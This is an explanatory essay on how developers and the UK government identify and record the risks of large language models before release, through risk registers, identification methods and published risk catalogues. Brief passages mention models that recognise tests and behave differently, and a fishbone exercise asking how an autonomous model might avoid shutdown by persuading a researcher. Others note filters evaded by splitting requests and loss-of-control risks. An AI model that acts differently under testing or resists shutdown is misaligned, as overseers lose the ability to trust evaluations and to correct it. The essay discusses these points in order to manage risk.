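# Identifying and balancing the risks of large language models before deployment: risk registers and rapid mitigation systems

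## What releasing a language model involves and how risk is managed

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Before releasing a new LLM, a developer has to work out what harm the model could cause, how likely and how serious that harm would be, and whether the benefits justify the risk that remains. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long used risk management to make such decisions, and AI developers and governments are now adapting it. It fits LLMs imperfectly, mostly because engineers developed it for products with a single purpose, which LLMs lack.

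### From training to release

An LLM is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and no programmer chooses them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of such a model into six stages. Developers first collect enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network repeatedly predicts pieces of the text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward the kinds of answer they want. They then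 build it into a system with features such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. The last two stages are deployment, then monitoring and updating.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model performs as they want. Before release, they also check for dangerous abilities, using standard sets of questions and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. These tests are needed because developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet determine it reliably by examining the weights. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that LLMs work by probability and plausibility. As a result, they sometimes invent answers that sound right.

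Companies often have their staff use a new model before releasing it, and the model can do damage at this stage even if it is never released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most advanced systems tend to be used internally first, and that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack formal procedures for the decision.

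### Forms of release

A developer can release a model externally in several ways, which differ mainly in how much control it keeps afterwards. The most cautious is to give access to a few chosen testers or customers. The developer can also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers, or put the model in a public product such as a chatbot app. In all these cases the model stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, add filters or switch the model off.

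A developer can release one model in more than one form. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a single model under two names. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic reached this arrangement in steps. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged a model of this class so disruptive that no existing safeguards would be enough, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version. That version was more capable than any earlier Anthropic release, so the decision to release it depended on its safeguards.

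Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download and run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot see who uses them or for what, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But publishing the weights also lets outside researchers examine the model directly, lets organisations with sensitive data run it on their own premises, and makes small firms and poorer countries less dependent on a few suppliers. The Lords committee printed a scale of release, drawn up by the policy researcher Irene Solaiman, that runs from closed models, where the developer has strong control over risk but outsiders can check very little, to open models, where the developer has weak control but outsiders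 can check a lot.

Openness is only a rough guide to danger. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release (which components are available) from access (who can actually use them). Most people cannot run a model that needs a room of expensive servers, even if its weights are free to download, whereas a closed chatbot with a simple app may reach many millions. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and retraining them takes computing power and skill.

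### Two definitions of risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), usually cited as Guide 51, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it for people who draft product safety standards. The probability depends on how many people the danger reaches, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product still carries some risk. It therefore recommends the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

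ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This effect can be good or bad. The standard is guidance for organisations of every kind, and they cannot be certified for following it.

The difference matters when a developer's interests conflict with other people's. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a scandal that drives customers away is a risk to the company, and so is the chance that a product sells better than expected. Losses to strangers count only if avoiding them is one of the company's objectives, whereas Guide 51 counts them regardless. Ziosi and colleagues therefore follow the sequence of steps in ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51's definition for the content of those steps. However, Guide 51 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, which covers stolen savings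 only if "property" is read broadly and barely covers discrimination.

### The five stages in one case

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot for everyday writing, such as letters, homework and office email. A fraudster could ask it to write thousands of messages that appear to come from the recipients' bank, each in good English and with a detail or two about the recipient. The company can work through this risk in the five stages that Ziosi and colleagues set out.

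The company first writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, and sets the criteria by which it will judge the risk. ISO/IEC say it must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the supplier did not intend but that follow from predictable human behaviour, such as email fraud. Most of the people at risk are not customers, and some are easier to deceive than others. The company needs to set its criteria before it sees the test scores, because afterwards it can always find a limit that its model meets. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, mostly set their criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt.

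In the identification stage, the company looks for risk sources (anything that can give rise to harm), the events that could follow, their consequences, and the safeguards already in place. In the case of fraud, the risk sources include the chatbot's fluency, its tendency to comply with any polite request, and its web access, which lets a fraudster look up where a victim works. The event is a recipient believing the message and transferring money. The consequences are lost savings and a wider loss of trust in real messages from banks. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' published policies concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, with less attention to tools and settings. This gap matters for fraud because a chatbot that can search the web and send email on its own poses a different risk from one that only drafts text. The company records its findings in a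 risk register, a maintained list of risks.

Analysis means estimating how likely the harm is and how bad. Some evidence exists. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which people took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Such figures bear on whether a victim would believe a message. They leave open how many fraudsters will try, and on that the record is thin, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to report what happened. So the company has to guess, and a sum with invented numbers shows what it is guessing at. Suppose fraudsters would use the chatbot to send 200,000 messages a year, one recipient in 1,000 would pay, the average payment would be £400, and banks would fail to recover three quarters of the money. The expected loss is:

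200,000 × 1/1,000 × £400 × 3/4 = £60,000 a year

This is the inherent risk, the risk before the company applies any safeguards.

Evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria. If the company decided at the planning stage to tolerate losses of at most £20,000 a year, the chatbot does not meet them. But a single total can mislead, because two hundred people losing £300 each and one person losing £60,000 of retirement savings add up to the same sum. This is a reason to follow ISO/IEC's advice and state acceptable levels of both likelihood and severity.

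The company next decides how to reduce the risks. ISO/IEC rank a design that removes the danger first, then guards, then information for the user, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. For the chatbot, design might mean leaving out the ability to send email. Guards would be filters on requests and the suspension of suspicious accounts, and information would be a usage policy, which will not stop a fraudster. The ranking is hard to apply to a chatbot because the skill needed to write a convincing scam is also needed to write a good letter from a real bank. The company cannot design that skill out, so it has to rely on guards. Users sometimes get round those by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Guards can also do harm. If the chatbot refuses every question about bank scams, it cannot help someone who wants to know whether the message on their phone is genuine.

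Suppose the safeguards together stop four messages in five. The expected loss falls to £12,000, which is the residual risk. The company evaluates again, finds that the result is under its limit and can release the chatbot, perhaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the result had been £30,000, the company would have repeated the process or held the chatbot back.

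The residual risk depends on how the model is released. Account suspensions and filters on the company's servers don't affect downloaded weights, so publishing the weights would push the residual risk back toward £60,000. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to respond to lower levels of dangerous ability in pre-release tests.

### Why general-purpose models strain the method

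The procedure in Guide 51 starts from a product's likely users and intended use. The intended use is easier to identify for a floor covering than for an LLM, because an LLM that drafts letters also writes code and explains chemistry, and other companies build it into products that its developer never sees. Fraud was an easy misuse to foresee, but Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

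Testing can leave some risks undetected. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers retrained models to sound warm. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or promoting conspiracy theories, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

An analyst of aircraft safety can also draw on decades of accident records. For LLMs, the nearest equivalent is a few public databases of AI incidents. Many of these rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent cases that attract attention, and none can include kinds of accident that have not happened yet. Evidence on how well safeguards work is also limited. Ziosi and colleagues note that some have never had a sustained trial in real conditions. A real developer would therefore struggle to defend the "four in five" figure in the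 fraud example.

The speed of change also makes risk harder to manage. A model's abilities can grow after its assessment, when users connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer over each answer. Some models now distinguish tests from real use, which makes a test that finds no problems harder to trust. ISO/IEC ask for a review of what risk is tolerable as technology and knowledge develop, but they wrote their guide for slower change. Fifteen years passed between its second and third editions, while Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months.

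### The Goldilocks problem

Developers and governments therefore have to decide on weak evidence. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called this a "Goldilocks" problem, in which lawmakers must balance innovation against risk with limited foresight. The committee drew two warnings from the history of the car. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of the new vehicles waving a red flag, a rule that "did not age well". Seatbelts date from 1885, yet British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

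The two mistakes are not equally easy to correct. Parliament could repeal the Red Flag Act, but no later law could help people who had already died for lack of a seatbelt. With LLMs, how easily a mistake can be corrected depends a lot on how the model is released, since a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but not from everyone who has downloaded the weights.

How long a company tests a model also affects who bears the losses. A company that tests for longer may lose customers to a less careful rival, and its would-be users go without something useful in the meantime. A company that tests too little passes much of the harm to outsiders, like the bank customers in the fraud case. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason why firms may invest too little in safety.

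The Lords committee thought that the British government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety. But it also said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms was naive, and it asked for mandatory tests of high-risk models and a published register of risks. Both positions raise the practical question of how much a developer should know about a model before letting people use it, and how fast the developer must be able to act on what it learns afterwards.

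## What a risk register records and how one is filled in

A risk register is a maintained list of the risks an organisation has identified. Each entry records what could cause a harm, how likely and how severe the harm would be, what the organisation is doing about it, who is responsible, and when someone will review it. A company releasing a language model starts the register when it identifies risks, then completes each entry as it analyses, evaluates and reduces the risk.

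Several other documents list risks and are easy to mistake for registers. A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, ideally so that each risk fits into exactly one. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, give an example from aviation, where risk managers trace human mistakes to either organisational weaknesses or unsafe acts by individuals, and then divide those acts into errors and violations. Public catalogues such as the MIT AI Risk Repository categorise AI risks in a similar way. A taxonomy can remind a company to consider fraud, but it contains no estimate of the risk from the company's own model and assigns nobody to make one. An incident database, such as the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, holds reports of past events, whereas most entries in a register concern events that may never happen. A safety framework is a developer's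 published policy on severe risks from all its frontier models. A register for one of those models would also cover less severe risks, such as a chatbot revealing a customer's address.

### The fields of an entry

Layouts vary, but an entry for a language model needs at least eight fields. The list below uses Ziosi and colleagues' definitions of source, event, consequence and safeguard, which they take from ISO's risk management vocabulary.

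- Source: one risk source, or several acting together. Some sources are harmful by nature, like high voltage or a pathogen, and safety engineers call these hazards. Others, such as poor data or confusion over who makes a decision, do harm only in certain circumstances.
- Event: the occurrence, or change in circumstances, that turns the source into harm. One event can have several causes and several consequences.
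- Consequence: what follows from the event, and for whom.
- Estimate: the inherent risk, given as a likelihood and a severity.
- Safeguards: the measures that make the event less likely or limit the damage afterwards, with the evidence that they work.
- Residual risk: the estimate again, with the safeguards in place.
- Owner: a named person who keeps the entry up to date and has the authority to act on it.
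- Trigger for review: a date, and also any development that would make the entry out of date sooner, such as a new tool for the model.

Recording the source separately from the event helps a company choose safeguards. If an entry consists only of the word "cyberattack", nobody can tell which safeguard it needs. If the company records a tool for running programs as the source and a break-in at a hospital as the event, it can ask whether to restrict the tool.

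The company also has to choose how finely to divide its risks. Koessler and Schuett warn that describing risks in more detail produces more of them, each with a lower rating. A company that splits "criminals use our model to break into networks" into forty entries, one for each technique, will record forty small risks instead of one large one. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping the level of detail as consistent as possible, since otherwise comparisons between entries mean little.

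### What an auditor needs

Someone reading the finished list cannot tell how the company arrived at it or what it left out. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want a register to include the scope and assumptions behind the entries, the methods used to find them, and a history of changes.

The scope states which version of the model the register covers, with which tools and for which users. An entry that assumes the model stays on the company's own servers no longer holds once the company publishes the weights, and an auditor can only notice this if someone wrote the assumption down. The record of methods shows whether the company used one method or several to search for risks, and whether a security specialist took part. The history shows who changed an estimate, when, and why. Without it, a team could lower a risk estimate after a disappointing test result and leave no record of the change.

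Scope is the hardest of these to define for language models because so many other companies build on them. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list the components a system depends on or to say who is responsible for the points where they connect. Some government agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a parts list for AI systems, to help with this.

The history should begin early. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. In it, 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deployment, and 94% wanted an assessment before training as well.

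### Finding the entries

Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 risk assessment methods in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They recommended ten for catastrophic AI risks, meaning harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. Of the four methods below, only the fishbone is among those ten. The other three are still common in industry, and their weaknesses show what is unusual about language models. The example for all four is an assistant that writes code, runs programs and searches the web.

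Hazard identification, or HAZID, is a structured brainstorming session held early in a project. The participants name possible hazards and note what might set each one off, what would follow and what safeguards exist. For the coding assistant, the session might include an engineer, a security specialist, a lawyer and someone who answers customers' complaints. Koessler and Schuett left HAZID out because it is little more than a plan for a meeting, and the participants need some other technique to generate the ideas. Brainstorming is also prone to groupthink, and some people never speak up. If the session takes place before a language model is trained, the team has to guess what the model will be able to do, whereas a team designing a pump knows roughly what it will do.

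The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, gives the meeting more direction. A facilitator combines the question "what if?" with a prepared list of guide words about matters such as timing and amount. Participants might ask what would happen if one customer sent ten thousand requests overnight, or if the new filter arrived a day later than the new model. SWIFT takes relatively little time. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a stricter, related method. It divides a system into elements and applies words like "no", "more" and "less" to each, to find departures from what the designers intended. "More flow" has a definite meaning in a chemical plant because an engineer chose the rate of flow, but nobody chose a correct level of skill at finding software flaws for the coding assistant, so "more" has nothing to refer to. Fixed lists also direct participants' attention, and guide words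 about timing and amount are unlikely to lead anyone to ask whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Koessler and Schuett prefer the fishbone method partly because it leaves participants freer.

The fishbone method works backwards from a harm. The team writes the harm at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, draws a bone for each broad category of cause, and asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett illustrate it with the failure of an aircraft tyre. The team might write mismatched tyres under "machinery", and under that the replacement of one old tyre with a newer type. For the coding assistant, the head could be a break-in at a hospital, with bones for the model, its tools, the company's procedures and the hospital's own defences. The team might find that the filter let the requests through because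 the attacker had split the job into harmless-looking pieces, and that the account monitor missed the pattern because it examined accounts one at a time and the attacker used six. A general discussion of "cyber risk" could easily have missed this last source of risk.

The same method can expose weaknesses in safety tests. Koessler and Schuett suggest asking how a model that acts on its own could avoid being shut down during a test. Specific questions might include whether it could persuade a researcher not to press the button and whether anyone is watching during shift changes.

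However, a fishbone diagram can't show causes that affect each other, as when one developer shortens its tests because a rival did, and the rival then shortens its own further. Koessler and Schuett advise against using the method for this kind of competition. If the team leaves out a category, the diagram also omits all the causes in it. The team also has to start from a harm it has already thought of.

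Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The team lists every part, the ways each could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure, and may add a score for ranking the failures. This works for some of the machinery around a language model. For example, an engineer can list on a worksheet that a request filter might miss a reworded question, block a legitimate one, or crash and let everything through. FMEA works poorly for the model itself, because engineers cannot divide the weights into parts with separate jobs as they would a braking system. In many cases of misuse, no part fails. For example, the assistant may write working code, as its developer intended, for someone who plans to use it to steal a hospital's files.

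Koessler and Schuett think FMEA may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which arise from interactions between many events. They suggest that companies with complex problems try system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the people and devices controlling a system can take a wrong action or fail to take a needed one. In their aircraft example, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, and two separate controllers then misjudge what the wheels are doing. The method is slow to learn and apply, and specialists still disagree about whether it finds more causes than older techniques or only different ones.

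Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, are more optimistic about the older techniques and show how developers could adapt FMEA and similar techniques to advanced AI. They may disagree with Koessler and Schuett less than it seems, because Koessler and Schuett said that companies should reconsider hardware methods if they began using one AI system to keep another in check, and many request filters are now AI models that do roughly this. A developer could reasonably use FMEA for the filter and a different technique for the model behind it. Koessler and Schuett also advise against relying on any single technique.

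### One entry from first idea to sign-off

At the HAZID session held by the coding assistant's developer, a security engineer says that a program able to find flaws in a customer's software can find them in anyone's. Someone writes "cyberattack" on the board, and after the meeting the engineer has to turn that word into a risk register entry.

She first narrows the risk to familiar attacks carried out faster, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A month later, the NCSC warned that British critical infrastructure would face AI-powered attacks within two years, and that cheap technology had left organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses (*Cyber chief*, 2026). In the event she records, a criminal group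 uses the assistant to find an unpatched flaw in a British organisation's network, breaks in and shuts systems down. She then uses a fishbone diagram to identify the sources of the risk.

The company has no record of such attacks to count, so it must estimate, and the estimates here are invented. Suppose criminals would make 400 attempts a year that they could not have made without the assistant, one in 20 would succeed, and each success would cost the victim £150,000:

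400 × 1/20 × £150,000 = £3,000,000 a year

An average like this hides the rare attack that spreads. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used it to show what happens to badly prepared systems. The engineer records losses on that scale on a separate line of the register and estimates their chance at 1 in 100 a year.

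Before testing began, the company had decided to accept ordinary losses of up to £500,000 a year and a chance of up to 1 in 500 a year of a loss in the tens of millions. The assistant fails on both counts. The company adds a filter that stops four attempts in five and an account monitor that stops half of the rest, leaving 40:

40 × 1/20 × £150,000 = £300,000 a year

This is under the limit, and a company in a hurry would stop here. But a reviewer objects that the attackers who get past both safeguards will be the skilled ones, and that one in eight of them might succeed. The loss is then £750,000, which is over the limit again. The company could raise the limit, though the history would show that it had done so after seeing the result. Instead, it lets only verified customers point the program-running tool at outside networks, which it expects to halve the remaining attempts:

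20 × 1/8 × £150,000 = £375,000 a year

Successful break-ins have fallen from 20 a year to 2.5, a factor of eight. If every break-in is equally likely to spread, the chance of a very large loss falls by the same factor, to 1 in 800. That assumption is doubtful, because skilled intruders probably do more damage. If their break-ins were twice as likely to spread, the chance would be 1 in 400 and the assistant would fail. The executive who has to accept the residual risk therefore signs for only three months, on condition that an outside team examines the assumption. The entry's owner does not sign, because he runs the safeguards and would be judging his own work.

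| Field | Entry, version 3 |
|---|---|
| Source | Skill at finding software flaws; a tool that runs programs; a monitor that checks accounts one at a time |
| Event | Criminals use the assistant to break into a British organisation's network and shut systems down |
| Consequence | Repair costs and lost work for the victim; at worst, an attack that spreads between hospitals |
| Inherent risk | £3 million a year; a 1 in 100 chance each year of a loss in the tens of millions |
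| Safeguards | Request filter; account monitor; verification of customers who use the tool on outside networks |
| Residual risk | £375,000 a year; a 1 in 800 chance each year of a loss in the tens of millions |
| Owner | Head of misuse prevention, who can switch the tool off without asking |
| Trigger for review | Three months; or a new tool, a confirmed attack, or a jailbreak that defeats the filter |
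| Scope and assumptions | Model on the company's servers; British victims; only attacks that need the assistant; all break-ins equally likely to spread |
| Method | HAZID session, then fishbone diagram |
| Changes | Version 1: no safeguards. Version 2: filter and monitor; reviewer raised attackers' success rate. Version 3: customer verification |

The invented figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But with the entry written out, someone who doubts the result can challenge the one-in-eight success rate or the assumption about spreading, and work out how much the answer would change.

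### Britain's public register and its unpublished one

Governments keep risk registers too. The British government assesses the most serious dangers to the country in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Tech Monitor reported that the 2023 edition was the first to feature AI.

When the Lords committee examined language models, it found little consistency in how experts described the size of a risk, so it borrowed the severity bands from that edition.

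| Band | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 |

The committee said it used the bands approximately. It expected the most immediate security risks from language models to have minor to moderate effects over the following three years. It thought catastrophic effects were unlikely in that period but could not be ruled out. On cost alone, WannaCry would count as "limited". The bands suit a country better than a company, because a chatbot that helped steal £60,000 a year in small frauds would fall below the lowest band, though the theft would matter a great deal to its victims. The bands also leave out harms such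 as discrimination, unless someone can express them as deaths, casualties or money.

In February 2024 the committee asked the government to publish an AI risk taxonomy and risk register, preferably in line with the National Security Risk Assessment. It did so because the public had no agreed framework for judging how large the risks were or which to address first.

The government already had a register, which the science minister, Lord Vallance, dated to 2023 in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024). A few weeks after the Lords reported, the technology minister had said in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024) that the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), owns the register, monitors the risks on it and finds owners for them across government.

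The science secretary, Donelan (2024), replied formally to the committee in April 2024. She said that the register was meant to be comprehensive, covering immediate risks such as bias as well as catastrophic ones, and that officials were making it consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, which met the request for alignment. She did not promise to publish the register in her response to the recommendations about risk. After the change of government that summer, Lord Vallance said only that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on their understanding of AI risks.

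As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the AI risk register. The clearest recent account of it is *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a Cabinet Office minister's reply to an MP who asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. He answered that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and that DSIT's own register included loss of control, but he did not say that the next edition would. So the public knows the entry exists but cannot see its estimate, its safeguards or its owner.

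The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed in July. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in it and reported that AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. The new risks include interference in democracy and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, attacks on water and digital infrastructure and on police systems. Language models could contribute to any of these, but a company or hospital would not find an account of the risks of AI itself in a national list of emergencies.

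There is a fair argument for secrecy, because a detailed entry on how criminals might get round a safeguard would help them do it. The government could handle this problem for AI as it does for terrorism, by classifying the full assessment and publishing a shorter one.

### A risk with no natural owner

Every entry needs an owner, but some risks don't have an obvious one. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* describes financial institutions that handle this by appointing one person to follow each type of risk, such as investment or liquidity risk. These people meet regularly as a committee to discuss new threats. This works well when a single firm can control the risk.

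A small company might build a debt-advice chatbot on another developer's model, and a customer might lose her home because the chatbot told her to ignore a court letter. The company cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that the chatbot exists. Donelan reported that early findings from the government's legal work suggested that businesses using AI may be answerable for risks they cannot fully understand or reduce, while existing law makes it hard to hold developers to account for some of the risks they create.

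The two companies could each keep an entry for the part of the risk they can change. The developer would own the model's tendency to give confident legal advice, and the small company would own the decision to offer such advice to people in debt. They would also need a contract specifying who must tell whom when something goes wrong. This arrangement splits one risk across two registers, and it fails if either company keeps its register secret from the other.

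Other risks cannot be traced to a pair of companies. The Lords committee lists gradual over-reliance, in which people hand more and more important decisions to machines without enough human involvement. This could result from thousands of separate, sensible purchases. In Britain the Home Office is responsible for AI's effects on fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse, and DSIT for measures that cut across departments, so over-reliance would presumably fall to DSIT. Having a default owner at least ensures that somebody keeps the entry up to date. But DSIT cannot change a company's model or an employer's habits the way the head of misuse prevention can switch off a tool. The register should record that limit, because otherwise naming an owner will make the risk look better managed than it is.

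### A risk nobody has thought of

A risk register can only include risks that someone has thought of. A company can still search for risks in ways that make surprises rarer, and prepare so that those that do occur cause less damage.

Sorting known risks into a taxonomy can expose an empty category, but a neat taxonomy can also look complete when it is not, as Koessler and Schuett warn and Ziosi and colleagues repeat. Checklists tend to miss "unknown unknowns". More open-ended questions catch more of them but require more expertise from the person answering. In scenario analysis, a team imagines several different futures and asks what could go wrong in each, so it at least has to look beyond the most likely one. The scenarios can also supply warning signs, since the team knows to worry if events start to follow a bad one. There is little evidence, though, that the imagined scenarios come true.

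Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that experts understood the warning signs for pandemics well but had not yet spelled them out for catastrophic AI risks. The committee asked the UK's AI Safety Institute to publish warning signs for these risks as an immediate priority.

Where likelihood is too uncertain to rate, Koessler and Schuett suggest that a company can instead rate its vulnerability by asking whether safeguards exist, how well they work, and how quickly the harm would arrive. For the coding assistant, the company could ask how long it would take to cut off every user's access to the program-running tool. The answer matters whatever the reason for the cutoff, including reasons no one has considered yet. An entry for "unexplained behaviour" that lists an owner and a tested way to switch things off would therefore be useful even with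 its source left blank.

Developers can find unexpected risks through red-teaming and early use by their own staff, and some also bring in outsiders. Before releasing GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Alignment Research Center early access to test whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI also launched a bug bounty in 2023, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Google DeepMind takes part in a similar scheme run by its parent company.

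These methods differ in how well they uncover new risks. The Alignment Research Center's test was designed to measure a danger that people had already named, not to discover others. Red-teamers with no script and employees using the model for ordinary work are more likely to find a risk that no one had listed. After release, companies can also learn from incident reports, studies of how people use the product, and interviews with outside experts, all of which international guidance on AI risk recommends. Developers have published little about how often any of this leads to a new entry in a register. Ziosi and colleagues still count identifying unknown risks and unprecedented events among the field's unsolved problems.

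## Published catalogues of AI risks and what they miss

A company that fears gaps in its risk register can compare it with published catalogues of AI risks. Researchers, governments and AI developers have produced dozens of these, nearly all since 2020. Some list hundreds of risks, while others focus on the gravest dangers and name only three or four.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest catalogue is a free online database that merges many of the others. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains how the database was built. Its March 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

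The team searched academic databases, followed citations and asked experts, which produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices to show them the most promising records first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when 50 in a row had been irrelevant. This stage yielded 43 frameworks, and experts' later suggestions brought the total to 74. To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of AI risks across several industries or places. This excluded lists about a single field, such as medicine.

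The team copied each risk word for word, so a danger that many frameworks list, such as a leak of personal data, appears many times among the 1,725 entries. About one entry in eight was too vague to place in a subject category or turned out not to be a risk.

Some frameworks describe how harm comes about and others describe kinds of harm, so Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries twice. Each time, they started with an existing classification and revised its categories until every risk fit. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it happens before or after deployment, with "other" as a third option for each. Their domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental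 harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

A fraudster might use a chatbot to write messages that seem to come from a bank. The causal taxonomy classifies this risk by entity (human), intent (intentional) and timing (post-deployment). The domain taxonomy places it under malicious actors, in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A company should cite that subdomain by name, because it is number 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, where 4.3 means cyberattacks.

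The causal label leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. When a fraudster uses a chatbot, the label "human" identifies the fraudster but not the chatbot features the developer can change. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems together, and partly for this reason they put 21% of the entries they sorted under "other".

The repository also shows how incomplete any one framework is. In August 2024, when it drew on 43 frameworks and had 23 subdomains, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that the most complete framework covered only 70% of the subdomains. In the March 2026 edition, the most complete one covers 20 of 24, or about 83%. The average has hardly changed, from 34% in 2024 to 8 of 24, or about 33%, in 2026. The real gaps are probably larger, since a framework with one sentence on a subject can count as covering it.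 The figures also leave out any risk that all 74 frameworks overlooked, because coverage is measured against their pooled list.

### Lists with fewer risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a shorter list for organisations that build or use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Its Generative AI Profile is a voluntary companion to its general guidance on AI risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, NIST released the final version on 26 July 2024 and aimed it at known risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. There are twelve:

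- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or confident invention
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional attachment
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
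- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning faults that enter through other firms' data or software

NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, so the order doesn't show which to tackle first. In the April draft, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST had asked readers whether it should sort them further.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a narrower purpose. Its safety chapter helps developers meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act on "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. It lists four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.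 Developers who sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The four are therefore a minimum, but a developer short of time may treat them as the complete list.

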